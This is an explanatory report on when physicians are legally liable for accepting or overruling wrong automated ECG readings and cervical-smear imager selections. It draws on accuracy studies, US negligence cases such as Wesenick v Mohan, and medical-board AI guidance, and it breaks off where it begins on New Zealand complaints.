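# Physicians' liability for signing wrong machine readings of ECGs and cervical smears

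## How does a machine reading become a signed medical report?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the chest and limbs. Doctors use it to look for heart attacks, disturbed rhythms and other heart disease. A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb, which a laboratory examines for cancer and precancerous changes. Computers help read both. Most ECG machines print a diagnosis above the tracing, and many laboratories use a scanner that picks out the cells on a slide most worth looking at.

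A machine reading consists of the measurements, printed diagnoses or selected cells that a device produces from an ECG or cervical smear. An over-read is a qualified person's own examination of the tracing or slide to accept, correct or reject the machine reading. If a wrong report injures a patient, liability depends heavily on who examined what and when.

### The ECG

A nurse or technician attaches the electrodes and starts the recording. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of three American heart societies, describes the next steps. The machine filters out noise from breathing, muscles and power lines. It finds the individual heartbeats, sorts ordinary beats from stray ones, and builds a typical beat for each lead (one of the twelve electrical views of the heart). It marks where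 each wave begins and ends, measures heights and intervals, and applies diagnostic rules to the measurements. Some programs use a decision tree with fixed thresholds, while others calculate a probability from a database of documented cases. The result is a few words of text, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "normal ECG", available almost at once.

Mistakes can occur before the software runs. A chest electrode 2 cm out of place can produce a false statement about a heart attack or a thickened heart muscle, and Kligfield and colleagues report that misplaced chest electrodes alter the computer's statement in up to 6% of recordings. The mistake is the operator's, but the printout looks the same as it would after a software error.

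*Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining steps at a large teaching hospital in the north-eastern United States. Staff take the tracing straight to an emergency physician, because the American Heart Association wants a clinician to check every chest-pain ECG within 10 minutes for the kind of heart attack that needs an artery reopened urgently. The tracing then goes into the chart for the treating physician, who cares for the patient and acts on the reading. A copy goes to the hospital's server, where a cardiologist, the confirming physician, reviews it and enters the final interpretation. The cardiologist's signature turns the provisional reading into the final report.

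The treating physician may therefore have acted, or sent the patient home, before anyone confirms the reading. At the hospital described in *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks*, a cardiologist or cardiology trainee over-reads every ECG from other departments within 24 hours. The paper proposes triage software under which nobody would over-read the normal ones. In general practice, there is often no cardiologist involved, and the treating physician also confirms the reading.

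American payment rules also affect who writes the report. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, normally pays for only one interpretation of an emergency-room ECG, the one used to diagnose and treat the patient, according to *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020) by Palmetto GBA, a contractor that processes Medicare claims. Palmetto GBA's *Second Interpretation of X-Rays and Electrocardiograms (EKGs)* explains that Medicare pays for another only in unusual circumstances, such as a questionable finding or a changed diagnosis. Under Medicare policy, the words "ECG normal" are not enough for payment, according to *X Ray EKG FAQ*, a guide from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), which suggests covering details such as rhythm, rate, intervals and any comparison with older tracings.

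*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the machine's text with the final text of 159,630 reports at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The confirming physicians had edited 31.3% of them. The rate was 42.2% in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023, though it fluctuated considerably in between. When the machine had printed "anterior infarct", which means heart-attack damage to the front of the heart, physicians deleted the phrase 44.6% of the time.

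In these figures, any change of wording counted as an edit, so an edit is not always the correction of an error. Eight physicians read more than half of the sample, and the researchers left out reports that no physician had reviewed. An unchanged report does not prove that anyone checked it, because the file looks the same whether the physician really agreed with the machine or gave only a formal sign-off, a signature without an examination capable of finding the machine's errors.

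### The smear

In the laboratory, a trained worker called a cytotechnologist (a "screener" in Britain and Ireland) reads smears first and refers abnormal ones to a pathologist. Traditionally, the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide under a microscope. An imager instead scans the slide first and directs the cytotechnologist to selected fields of view.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003, and Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM* reproduces the agency's summary. The imager chooses 22 fields on the slide and stores their coordinates, and a motorised microscope brings each one into view. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing abnormal in these fields, they finish the case without examining the rest of the slide. If any field looks abnormal, they screen the whole slide and can mark cells for the pathologist.

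The imager's weakness is that diseased cells may lie outside the fields it selects. In a test on 33 slides from women with confirmed cancer, it selected fields with cancerous or precancerous cells on every slide. In the larger clinical study, cytotechnologists using the imager detected 82.0% of smears with borderline or worse abnormalities, compared with 75.6% by the manual method. The 82.0% figure does not show whether smears were missed because the imager failed to select the abnormal cells or because a cytotechnologist saw and dismissed them, although a court might treat those two failures very differently.

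An imager's error is also harder to catch than an ECG program's. A physician can check a false reading of "atrial fibrillation" against the tracing on the same page, but if an imager selects 22 ordinary fields and leaves out the abnormal cells, nothing in those fields shows the cytotechnologist that it made a mistake.

Newer equipment narrows that gap somewhat. MLO's *Hologic announces FDA-cleared digital cytology system* (2024) reported the FDA clearance of Hologic's Genius system, which digitally images the whole slide and shows a gallery of selected cells beside the image. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a gallery of five rows of six main images, with six more per row on request. Users must review the entire gallery and, if still uncertain, examine the glass slide itself. The same document makes the reviewer responsible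 for the validity of the interpretation.

Many smears never reach a doctor. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the laboratory's technical supervisor, in practice a pathologist, to confirm every smear read as showing abnormal cells or reactive or reparative changes, and to sign the report. They don't require this for a smear that the cytotechnologist reads as plainly negative. The laboratory must rescreen at least 10% of its negative cases before reporting them, including some from women at higher risk, but an experienced cytotechnologist may do the rescreening. Whether a pathologist can be liable for a slide he or she never examined is a separate legal question.

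Some cervical smears have been reported with less human review than others. When the FDA approved the ThinPrep imager, a competing device called FocalPoint could already set aside up to 25% of slides as needing no further review.

Two other federal rules matter when a claim arises. No one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories may not treat that limit as a target. When a patient is found to have a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine any normal smears of hers from the previous five years that it still holds, which can reveal an abnormality that was missed.

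### What a patient has to prove

Claims over a wrong report are usually claims in negligence, the part of civil law that compensates people for harm caused by carelessness. The patient has to prove that the reader owed them a duty of care, that the reader breached it by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused the injury (causation), and that there was an injury to compensate (damage). The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent practitioner of the same kind in the same circumstances. A wrong report does not by itself prove a breach, since competent readers also make mistakes. A claim over a careless report may still fail if the patient would have had the same treatment and outcome anyway.

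Someone who reads a tracing or slide can be personally liable for their own negligence, and their employer or other principal can be vicariously liable for it. A hospital or laboratory can be vicariously liable even if its managers did nothing wrong, but the patient must still show that the reader was negligent.

A product liability claim is a claim against the maker or seller of a device, alleging that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective. It does not require proof that the reader was careless. One misread tracing could in principle lead to claims against the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer together.

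### Right or wrong, followed or overruled

A machine reading can be right or wrong, and the reader can follow it or overrule it. That gives four combinations.

| | Reader follows the machine | Reader overrules the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | The printout reads "atrial fibrillation". The doctor agrees, and the patient gets a blood thinner that the patient needs. | The printout reads "acute infarct". The doctor takes the pattern for a harmless variant and sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. |
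| **Machine wrong** | The imager's 22 fields contain no abnormal cells, although the slide does. The cytotechnologist reports a negative smear. | The printout reads "anterior infarct". The cardiologist sees that an electrode was too high and deletes the phrase. |

The table doesn't fit smears exactly, because a 22-field imager selects cells but offers no diagnosis. "Overruling" the imager therefore means dismissing abnormal cells in a field it correctly selected.

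Most of the legal trouble arises when the reader accepts a wrong machine reading or overrules a correct one. A reader who corrects a wrong reading produces a correct final report, but the treating physician may already have acted on the provisional text. When the reader accepts a correct machine reading, a patient who does badly has no grounds for complaint about the reading.

A printed diagnosis sways readers whether or not it is correct. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which hospital residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. Seeing the interpretation raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68% when the computer was right, and cut it from 57% to 48% when the computer was wrong. Even with a correct interpretation in front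 of them, residents misread nearly a third of the tracings. Presumably not all of these errors were deliberate overrulings, but it is common enough to matter that a resident gets a tracing wrong when the computer has it right.

### How an error reaches the patient

Lindow and colleagues also studied machine errors in ordinary practice. They collected ECGs recorded in the first half of 2016 at all 31 primary health care centres in Region Kronoberg, in southern Sweden, and kept those on which the computer had printed "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter". Both are rhythm disorders in which the upper chambers of the heart beat too fast. Because both raise the risk of stroke, doctors often prescribe anticoagulants (blood thinners), which can cause serious bleeding.

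There were 988 such patients. Two experienced readers re-examined the tracings, a third joined them for the doubtful ones, and they settled each diagnosis by consensus. The computer was wrong in 89 cases, or 9%. It did much worse on flutter (27 wrong out of 80) than on fibrillation (62 out of 908). Extra heartbeats, which make a normal rhythm irregular, caused about half of the errors.

The researchers then found the primary care physician's own interpretation in the patients' notes for 77 of the 89 cases. The physician had corrected the computer in 41 and accepted its error in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants that they did not need, and one was referred for cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm. In nine cases somebody asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

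None of the twelve had a major bleed on record, and five later got the right diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. A patient in this group might well show a breach of duty but would have little damage to claim for, so a physician can accept many wrong machine readings before one leads to a lawsuit.

The study is limited because it was retrospective and relied on what doctors had written down, which seldom shows how closely they had looked at the tracing. Twelve patients are too few to say how often such treatment causes serious harm. The centres all used one program, and the doctors were generalists who corrected 53% of the computer's errors, while physicians in two hospital studies that Lindow and colleagues cite corrected 76% and 85%. The sample was drawn only from tracings on which the computer had reported fibrillation or flutter, so it contains no case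 in which the computer missed them.

For errors in both directions there is a Polish study by Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*. They recorded ECGs from 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints and compared the machine's reading with that of two cardiologists, who had not seen it. About 39% of the machine readings were wrong in some respect. The count is approximate, since the paper gives 208 misread tracings in one place and 193 in another. Sorted by type, the errors among the 193 were these:

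| Finding | Machine reported it wrongly | Machine missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) | 31 | 43 |
| Conduction faults (delayed or blocked electrical signals) | 42 | 28 |
| Rhythm disturbances | 41 | 33 |
| Enlarged or thickened heart chambers | 4 | 18 |

In one example, a 57-year-old man had an early heartbeat, and the machine reported the pause that normally follows one as a serious form of heart block. Errors were more common in people aged 60 and over (46%) than in younger people (32%).

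The 39% comes from one device and from patients with symptoms, so it can't be applied to ECGs in general. Deutsch and colleagues studied a fairly young group of emergency patients, all with ECGs that the machine had labeled "normal" or "otherwise normal". Cardiologists disagreed with 3.3% of the 2,275 readings, and none of the disagreements involved the type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment.

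Computers have long had trouble reading ECGs from patients with pacemakers. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) reported that physicians had to revise 13.2% of computer rhythm statements at its Weill Cornell hospital, and that nearly half of the inaccurate statements came from patients with pacemakers. Chiu and colleagues found that physicians at Cedars-Sinai still deleted 58.2% of the machine's pacemaker-related terms in a study period that ended in 2023.

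## What does a doctor owe the patient when confirming a machine's reading?

American courts usually base a doctor's duty of care on a physician-patient relationship. Cardiologists who over-read a hospital's ECGs never meet most of the patients, so if sued, they may argue that no such relationship existed.

Whether a doctor owes the patient a legal duty depends mostly on what the doctor did about the patient's care. The decisions showing this come from American states, whose rules differ, and concern telephone advice, X-rays and routine ECG readings. None of them depended on a machine reading, so they apply to machine readings only by analogy.

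### Duty without meeting the patient

In *Wesenick v Mohan* (2022), the Michigan Court of Appeals considered a cardiologist who advised on a patient by telephone without ever looking at the patient's ECG. Jay Wesenick, aged 53, had come to an emergency room with palpitations. In three of the chest leads, a part of his ECG tracing called the ST segment was lower than normal. A raised ST segment is the classic sign of a heart attack that needs an artery reopened urgently. Experts for Wesenick's estate testified that a lowered ST segment in those three leads can also indicate such a heart attack, with damage to the back wall of the heart. His blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, was about 160 times the top of the normal range.

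The emergency physician, Ernest Sorini, thought this was a less urgent kind of heart attack. At 10:24 p.m. he phoned the cardiologist on call, Kuchunni Mohan, and described the findings. By Sorini's account, Mohan told him to put Wesenick in the stepdown unit, one level below intensive care, and said "I'll take it from there". Mohan did not remember the call but was certain he had never seen the tracing, although he could have asked Sorini to text it to him. Another doctor formally requested a consultation at 1:30 a.m. At 8:30 a.m. a nurse called a different cardiologist, who took Wesenick for catheterization within 15 minutes and found a completely blocked graft. Wesenick died shortly afterwards.

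Mohan argued that he owed no duty until the formal request. When the duty began also mattered for causation, because one of the estate's experts testified that treatment within six hours of the start of the heart attack would probably have saved Wesenick. By that expert's timing, Sorini called about four hours into the heart attack, and the formal request came at 1:30 a.m., about seven hours in. Mohan therefore had about two hours to act if his duty began with the call, but none if it began with the request.

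The court rejected the argument. In an earlier Michigan case, *Oja v Kin*, a specialist on call had told the hospital that he was unwell and that it should find someone else, and the judges held that being on call did not create a duty. Mohan, however, had listened to a description of the patient and given directions, which Sorini took as instructions. The court pointed out that Mohan could have declined to give an opinion until someone consulted him formally. It concluded on that evidence that he had entered into a physician-patient relationship.

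Because the ruling came before trial, the court had to read the disputed evidence in the estate's favour. It left the jury to decide whether the standard of care required Mohan to examine the tracing or to suspect a heart attack in the back wall of the heart, and whether earlier treatment would have saved Wesenick. The judges wrote that a jury that found no such requirement would probably find for Mohan. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later Michigan courts, and it contains nothing about any diagnosis the ECG machine printed.

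An older decision by the same court, *NBD Bank, NA v. Barry* (1997), is closer to the confirming physician's situation and favours the doctor. The plaintiff argued that Dr Barry had a doctor-patient relationship with a hospital patient partly because he had read one of the patient's ECGs. The court found no duty. Barry had read the ECG as part of his routine work for the department of internal medicine, and the lawsuit concerned his informal advice to a colleague. A patient injured by a misread ECG would be suing over the reading itself, so the decision leaves that claim open. A defendant would still cite it to argue that routine departmental reading does not make the reader every patient's doctor.

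Arizona courts have gone further in the patient's favour. In *Diggs v. Arizona Cardiologists* (2000), an emergency physician briefly discussed Cynthia Diggs's severe chest pain with a cardiologist and sent her home, where she died of a heart attack about three hours later. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the cardiologist, but the appeal court revived it. According to JSH's *Medical Liability* (2025), a law firm's guide to Arizona law, the cardiologist owed Diggs a duty because he had voluntarily undertaken to provide his expertise.

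The Arizona Supreme Court extended the idea to a doctor who only read images in *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004). A radiologist had read Christine Stanley's chest X-ray to screen her for tuberculosis before she started a job. He was not treating her, but the court held that he owed her reasonable care. Because nobody else had reviewed the film, he was in a unique position to prevent harm, and he could expect that she would want to know about anything life-threatening. That reasoning fits a cardiologist who is the only qualified person to examine a tracing, but it fits less well when an emergency physician has already read the same ECG.

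California's courts are stricter about when a doctor owes a duty. In a 2024 case summarised by the *Professional Negligence Law Reporter*, an emergency physician consulted a cardiologist, who did not accept the patient's transfer. The appeal court found no duty, because the cardiologist had not examined the patient or taken charge of her care. Other disputes depend on facts that a judge cannot decide from written filings alone, and the Tennessee Supreme Court sent one such case, *Kelley v. Middle Tennessee Emergency Physicians, P.C.* (2004), back to the trial court.

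A confirming physician resembles the Arizona radiologist more than the California cardiologist. The hospital has assigned the tracing, the physician has accepted the work, and other doctors will act on the signed report. Most courts would probably find a duty on those facts, though a defendant in Michigan has some grounds to dispute one.

### What the signature adds

Once the confirming physician owes a duty, blaming the computer is weak as a complete defence. The treating physician already had the machine's text. By signing, the cardiologist tells the treating physician that a doctor has judged the tracing, and Medicare pays for the reading on that basis. One of the estate's experts in the Wesenick case testified that a cardiologist who joins a patient's care is "on the hook for knowing what the EKG showed". He was a witness for one side and was speaking of a consultant, but the point is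 stronger for a doctor whose whole task is to read the tracing.

Signing a report can take very little effort. At the hospital in *Everhart v. Coshocton Cty. Mem. Hosp* (2013), an Ohio appeal, a radiologist released a colleague's X-ray report by pressing a button on a computer, without reviewing the colleague's work. A doctor had at least read that film, but if a physician confirms a machine's ECG reading the same way, no expert may have read the tracing.

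A doctor who signs a machine's reading as a formality is liable only if a competent review would have caught the error. Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, describe a 50-year-old woman in Japan who went to her family doctor with dizziness and a pulse of 35. The machine printed "first degree" heart block, a delay in the electrical signal, when the signal was not getting through at all. She later received a pacemaker. Katoh and colleagues thought the true diagnosis was apparent from the tracing, so a doctor who had signed that printout would have been hard to defend. They also warn that even experts can struggle to recognise P waves, the small deflections that mark each beat of the heart's upper chambers. If the machine had misread those, a careful doctor might have missed the error too, in which case the careless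 signature would not have caused the harm.

The printout can help a defendant modestly, as some evidence that the mistake was understandable. But it is equally evidence that the doctor followed the machine without thinking.

### When trusting the device could be reasonable care

A better argument for the doctor is that negligence law requires reasonable care, and doctors reasonably trust instruments all the time. Sorini accepted the laboratory's measurement of Wesenick's troponin level, and the appeal opinion records no complaint that he didn't have it repeated. If an ECG program is as reliable for some finding as a laboratory analyser, accepting its result may be just as reasonable. A compulsory second look also takes time from other patients, and a tired reader may overrule a correct result.

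Some of the evidence is encouraging. Katoh and colleagues examined 50,000 consecutive, already over-read ECGs from medical check-ups and found an inappropriate automated diagnosis in 1,108, or about 2.2%. According to *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a December 2025 review, newer deep-learning programs rival expert clinicians at detecting acute heart attacks and several other conditions, and surpass them in some areas. Kraik and colleagues mention a proposal by some researchers that physicians look only at the tracings the device calls abnormal, but they think this would increase the risk of a wrong interpretation.

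A program's overall accuracy is limited evidence that a doctor acted reasonably in accepting a particular statement. If 500 of 50,000 tracings showed something dangerous, a program that missed all 500 and read the rest correctly would still be 99% accurate. The defence needs the error rate for the statement the doctor accepted, in patients like the one who was injured. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians deleted "sinus rhythm", the normal heart rhythm, from 4.9% of the reports on which the machine had printed it, and "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 90.3%. Deletions are only a rough guide to error, but no doctor could reasonably trust those two statements equally.

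Which patients are tested matters just as much. Among the errors in the Japanese check-ups, 4.9% involved atrial fibrillation, and most of those were false alarms. In a cardiovascular outpatient clinic, the machines more often missed fibrillation, and these misses accounted for 51 of 272 consecutive errors. A doctor in the clinic could not rely on the figures from the check-ups. Katoh and colleagues also advise checking a device's measurement methods and criteria before applying their results to it, which is difficult when manufacturers do not disclose the details.

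The evidence for relying on the machine is strongest so far for ruling out heart attacks that need urgent treatment. In 2,275 readings, Deutsch and colleagues found no such heart attack that the machine had called normal, though the true rate could still be up to about 1 in 760 at 95% confidence. That might justify an emergency physician finishing with one patient before looking at the next patient's "normal" tracing. It would not justify a cardiologist signing the final report without reading it, since the cardiologists in that study disagreed with some of the readings on other points.

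A full reliance defence would need a trial that compared the machine alone with the machine plus an over-read, and followed the patients to see who came to harm. It would also need evidence that the hospital used the tested software version and made a good recording. Smulyan (2018) observes in *The Computerized ECG* that the computer is not to blame for errors caused by muscle noise or swapped leads, so somebody has to check for them. The patient's symptoms must also give no reason to doubt the reading. Relying on a "normal" printout is easier to defend for a healthy job applicant than for a patient with a troponin level like Wesenick's. The defence is weaker if the manufacturer's instructions require a physician to review the reading.

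It also matters who relies on the machine. A general practitioner who accepts an ECG report signed by a cardiologist is trusting the cardiologist's over-read, but the cardiologist cannot so easily argue that it was reasonable to leave that work to the program.

### How professional statements become evidence

Jurors do not know how a cardiologist should read an ECG, so the parties usually need medical experts to describe the standard of care. Mohan objected that the estate's expert was only describing personal habits and was judging with hindsight. The Michigan Court of Appeals disagreed, because the expert had spoken of cardiologists generally and had used only facts available to Mohan at the time. The cardiologist who eventually treated Wesenick helped the estate by agreeing that he routinely reviewed the ECG when called to consult on a cardiac patient.

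A published statement from a professional body is also evidence of what competent doctors do. An expert can cite it to show that others in the field agree, and a lawyer can use it to question an opposing witness who disagrees. Courts differ on how far the jury may treat the document itself as proof. However it is used, the jury may prefer other evidence.

A patient's lawyer would naturally cite the 2007 joint statement of the American heart societies. The societies classed computer interpretation as an aid to the human reader and wrote that all computer-based reports require physician over-reading. They cited a European comparison in which the typical program classified 91.3% of ECGs correctly and the typical cardiologist 96.0%. The defence could reply that the programs in that comparison are long out of date, that the recommendation sets no deadline for the over-read, and that the societies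 have no power to make law.

In a passage that fits Wesenick's tracing, the same societies noted that lowered ST segments at the front of the chest may be electrically equivalent to raised ones at the back, which the estate could have used. In the same statement, the societies also warned that treatment guidelines may, if taken literally, require "ST elevation", which would have helped Mohan.

Later publications also call for over-reading. Schläpfer and Wellens (2017), in *Computer-interpreted electrocardiograms*, called confirmation by an experienced reader essential and noted that published reports repeatedly recommend it. Katoh and colleagues, writing for a Japanese task force, also called over-reading by expert physicians essential, citing Schläpfer and Wellens. This agreement is good evidence of professional opinion, which largely makes up the standard of care. It is weaker evidence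 that over-reading prevents injuries, because the publications rely on one another. The review *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003) found that most proposed standards for training and testing ECG readers were based on consensus rather than on trials that included patient outcomes.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license American doctors, addressed AI more broadly in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). It holds the physician ultimately responsible for using an AI tool. A doctor who follows the AI's recommendation should be ready to give a reason, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record why. The FSMB considers it a violation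 of professional duty to apply no human judgment to the output.

Applied to ECGs, this would make signing off as a formality a breach of professional duty, whether or not the machine was right. It is unclear how far the statement applies to ECG programs. FSMB describes AI as trained by machine learning, but many ECG programs follow fixed rules written by people. A defendant could argue that the statement does not cover these programs. A patient's lawyer would answer that FSMB claims only to apply the existing standard for any health care tool.

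FSMB also wrote that physicians should be accountable for "any harms that occur" through their use of AI. Negligence law holds them liable only if they were careless. The standards differ partly because FSMB was advising licensing boards, which can discipline a doctor for poor practice that injured nobody.

The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) lists FSMB's statement among its references. It allows penalties from a letter of concern to loss of the licence, and the board has discretion to judge each case. In *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* (2024), the Oregon Medical Board expects doctors to guard against complacency no matter who introduced the AI into the practice. That would cover a cardiologist who had no say in which ECG machines the hospital bought.

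The guidance may change. In May 2026 the FSMB announced a working group to reassess the 2024 policy, particularly for AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). If the boards came to accept unsupervised readings for some purposes, doctors who rely on a machine could cite a professional statement in their own support. It would help them less with readings they signed before the change, because the standard of care is the one that applied when they signed.

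### When the patient has already gone home

Reading a tracing correctly and passing on a correction are separate duties, and a doctor can perform one but fail in the other. Suppose an emergency physician accepts a printed "normal ECG" on Monday evening and discharges the patient. On Tuesday the cardiologist sees signs of poor blood supply to the heart, deletes "normal" and signs the corrected report. The cardiologist has read the tracing correctly, but the patient is at home and doesn't know about the correction.

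The clearest examples come from radiology, because radiologists have long reviewed emergency X-rays after the patient has left. ED Legal Letter's *Procedures for handling diagnostic errors will keep you out of court*, a newsletter article from about 2002, describes several claims from its author's files. In one, *Anderson v. Ruloff*, an emergency physician read a 58-year-old man's chest X-ray as normal. The next day a radiologist noticed a possible 2 cm mass and recommended a scan. There was no record that anyone told the emergency department, the patient or his own doctor. Six months later the mass had doubled in size and the cancer had spread.

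The emergency physician, who had missed the mass, settled for $50,000. An expert was prepared to say that most emergency physicians would have missed it too. The family concentrated on the radiologist and the hospital, and won a multimillion-dollar judgment at trial. The radiologist had read the film correctly, so the dispute was about what happened to the report afterwards. A trial judgment sets no precedent, but this one shows that an accurate report gives little protection if nobody acts on it.

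The Ohio Court of Appeals considered the same problem for a doctor who was meant to receive a report. Todd Everhart had a chest X-ray after a car crash in 2003, and the emergency physician read it as normal. A radiologist later reported a patch on the lung but did not fill in the form that would have alerted the emergency department to the disagreement. Everhart learned of the patch only in 2006, when he had advanced lung cancer, and he died that year. His widow sued Dr Hamza, among others. The hospital had assigned Hamza as Everhart's doctor for any follow-up, but Hamza had never seen him and denied receiving the report.

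The court held that Hamza's arrangement with the hospital did not alone create a duty to Everhart. The duty would arise if Everhart contacted him or the report reached him, and Hamza accepted that he would have had to contact the patient if he had received it. Nobody could prove that the report had arrived, but staff testified that they routinely put such reports in doctors' mailboxes, and the court thought this enough to send the question to a jury. On this reasoning, a follow-up doctor who never receives a corrected ECG may owe the patient nothing, while the people who should have sent it remain exposed to liability. An emergency physician is in a different position because he or she has already treated the patient.

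ED Legal Letter also describes a claim over an ECG, *Adamian v. Glendale Memorial Hospital*. A 70-year-old man went to a California emergency department in March 1995 with chest pain, and the emergency physician read his ECG as showing "no acute changes". The next day a cardiologist compared it with a tracing from February and wrote that the differences might be due to poor blood supply, but did not contact anyone. Three days later the man was in hospital with a heart attack. He died of internal bleeding and organ failure, which his doctors attributed to blood-thinning treatment.

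His family sued the hospital and three doctors, who settled for a nominal sum. The cardiologist argued in defence that the changes did not look acute. Causation was also doubtful, because with earlier treatment he might have received more of the blood thinners that apparently killed him. The case shows why a duty to communicate is harder to define for ECGs than for a broken bone. Two tracings from the same person often differ slightly, and the newsletter's author found no developed criteria for when a difference justifies a call.

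Calling about every difference would also have drawbacks, since the later reader can be wrong. In a study of 12,099 emergency X-rays that the newsletter cites, radiologists and emergency physicians disagreed on 121. Twenty of those patients came back for further tests, and in 11 of the 20 the radiologist had reported an abnormality that wasn't there.

For that reason the newsletter recommends that the cardiologist speak directly to an emergency physician on duty, who can compare the new finding with the patient's notes and decide whether to call. The department should keep a log of each disagreement and what it did about it. The cardiologist can spot a disagreement only if he or she knows what the first doctor thought, so the newsletter suggests that an emergency physician who accepts the printout write "agree with computer interpretation" on the tracing. The cardiologist then knows which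 diagnosis the patient went home with, although the note is poor evidence that the emergency physician looked at the tracing.

A considered decision not to call the patient can be defensible. In *Radiology over-reads*, Pilcher describes a 52-year-old man who was diagnosed with chest wall pain and sent home. His discharge instructions promised that the hospital would notify him if the radiologist's reading differed. The radiologist found a markedly enlarged heart and sent the report to the emergency department and to the man's own doctor. An emergency physician reviewed it, decided that it did not change the treatment, and wrote nothing down. The man died 24 days after his visit. The jury found for the defence, and an appeal court agreed that the hospital had broken its promise but had not breached the standard of care. Pilcher warns doctors not to count on the same result elsewhere.

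A cardiologist may have to do more than a radiologist would. LSU Law's *Cardiology* says that cardiologists who review routine ECGs take on a duty to ensure that someone acts properly on the results. Because they also treat patients, they should know whether the patient's drugs are safe given the ECG findings and intervene if they are not, and they may have to do a full evaluation if the tracing is dangerous. *Cardiology* cites no decision for this, and the Michigan ruling on Dr Barry's routine ECG reading supports the opposite view. Telephoning the treating physician about a dangerous finding is a much smaller demand, and a cardiologist who found the error but did not call would have difficulty justifying that.

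Even a prompt call can come too late to save the patient. After Cynthia Diggs died in Arizona, a second cardiologist gave her ECG its official reading, as the hospital's routine required, and confirmed that she had been having a heart attack while in the emergency department. The reading gave her family evidence against the doctors who had sent her home.

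## What has happened when an ECG's computer reading was wrong, or was right and ignored?

Accounts of legal claims over ECGs seldom record the computer's reading. In those that do, the computer had usually labeled the tracing abnormal, and the doctor had disagreed or had not read the computer's interpretation. Cases in which a doctor accepted a false "normal" reading are much harder to find, though this may reflect how claims end more than how courts judge them.

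### The $6 million settlement

Pilcher (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Insights*, describes a 34-year-old American with no history of heart disease who had had chest pain for a few days. He came to an emergency department in a cold sweat, with crushing pain that ran down his left arm. The ECG computer reported signs of ischaemia (poor blood supply). The emergency physician read the ECG and the blood tests as normal. An internist admitted him and discharged him two days later with a diagnosis of anxiety and stress. He had not seen a cardiologist or had a stress test or an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries).

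The hospital told him to see a cardiologist, and he went three times in the next three months, complaining of chest pain each time. The cardiologist prescribed nitroglycerin, which helped, but never looked at the hospital record or the original ECG. Then the man had a massive heart attack. He survived with a badly damaged heart, and his kidneys failed, which ruled out the heart transplant his doctors recommended.

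He sued the emergency physician and others. His three experts and the defence's expert agreed that the first ECG showed significant ischaemia, but the emergency physician insisted that it was normal. "I always disregard the computer reading," he said, explaining that he had more experience than the computer. The internist pointed out that the patient had seen a cardiologist as instructed, and the cardiologist replied that the ECG was normal by the time he saw the patient. The case settled before trial for $6 million. Pilcher does not say how much each defendant paid.

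The patient's lawyer seems to have written about the same case, since the sum and the main facts match. In *How a Misread ER EKG Cost a Hospital 6 Million Dollars*, Oginski Law blames the emergency physician for giving the patient a false sense of security. The firm describes the printout in stronger terms than Pilcher does, saying in *Emergency Room Doctor Misreads EKG Causing Heart Damage* that the computer repeatedly found the ECG "markedly abnormal". Pilcher's milder wording is safer to rely on, because a law firm's website is partly advertising.

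The patient could have proved the misreading without the computer's reading, because experts on both sides saw ischaemia in the tracing itself. The computer's reading helped show how the mistake happened. A doctor who considers a printed warning and rejects it for a reason has made a judgment that other doctors can assess, but this doctor testified that he habitually rejected such warnings. At trial, a jury would have heard that testimony and seen a young man who could barely walk. Both probably raised the settlement amount, but no reasons are given for a settlement, so nobody can say by how much.

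The doctor's distrust had some basis. NEJM Clinician summarised a study of 2,222 ECGs from intensive-care patients admitted for something other than a suspected heart attack. The machine printed "ACUTE MI" (acute heart attack) on 46 of them. A cardiologist who knew nothing about the patients' condition agreed with only 18 of the 46. But heart attacks were uncommon among those patients, so one would expect a large share of the alarms to be false. The same warning is much more likely to be true for a man with crushing chest pain, and a doctor who ignores it for everyone doesn't allow for that.

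### Three complaints in New Zealand

Patients in New Zealand can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an official who decides whether a doctor or clinic has breached a national code of patients' rights, which includes the right to services provided with reasonable care and skill. The test for a breach resembles the standard of care in negligence, except that a doctor can breach the code without causing injury. The Commissioner can find a breach and recommend an apology, but does not award damages. Injured patients generally cannot sue for compensation, because a public insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), pays it instead.

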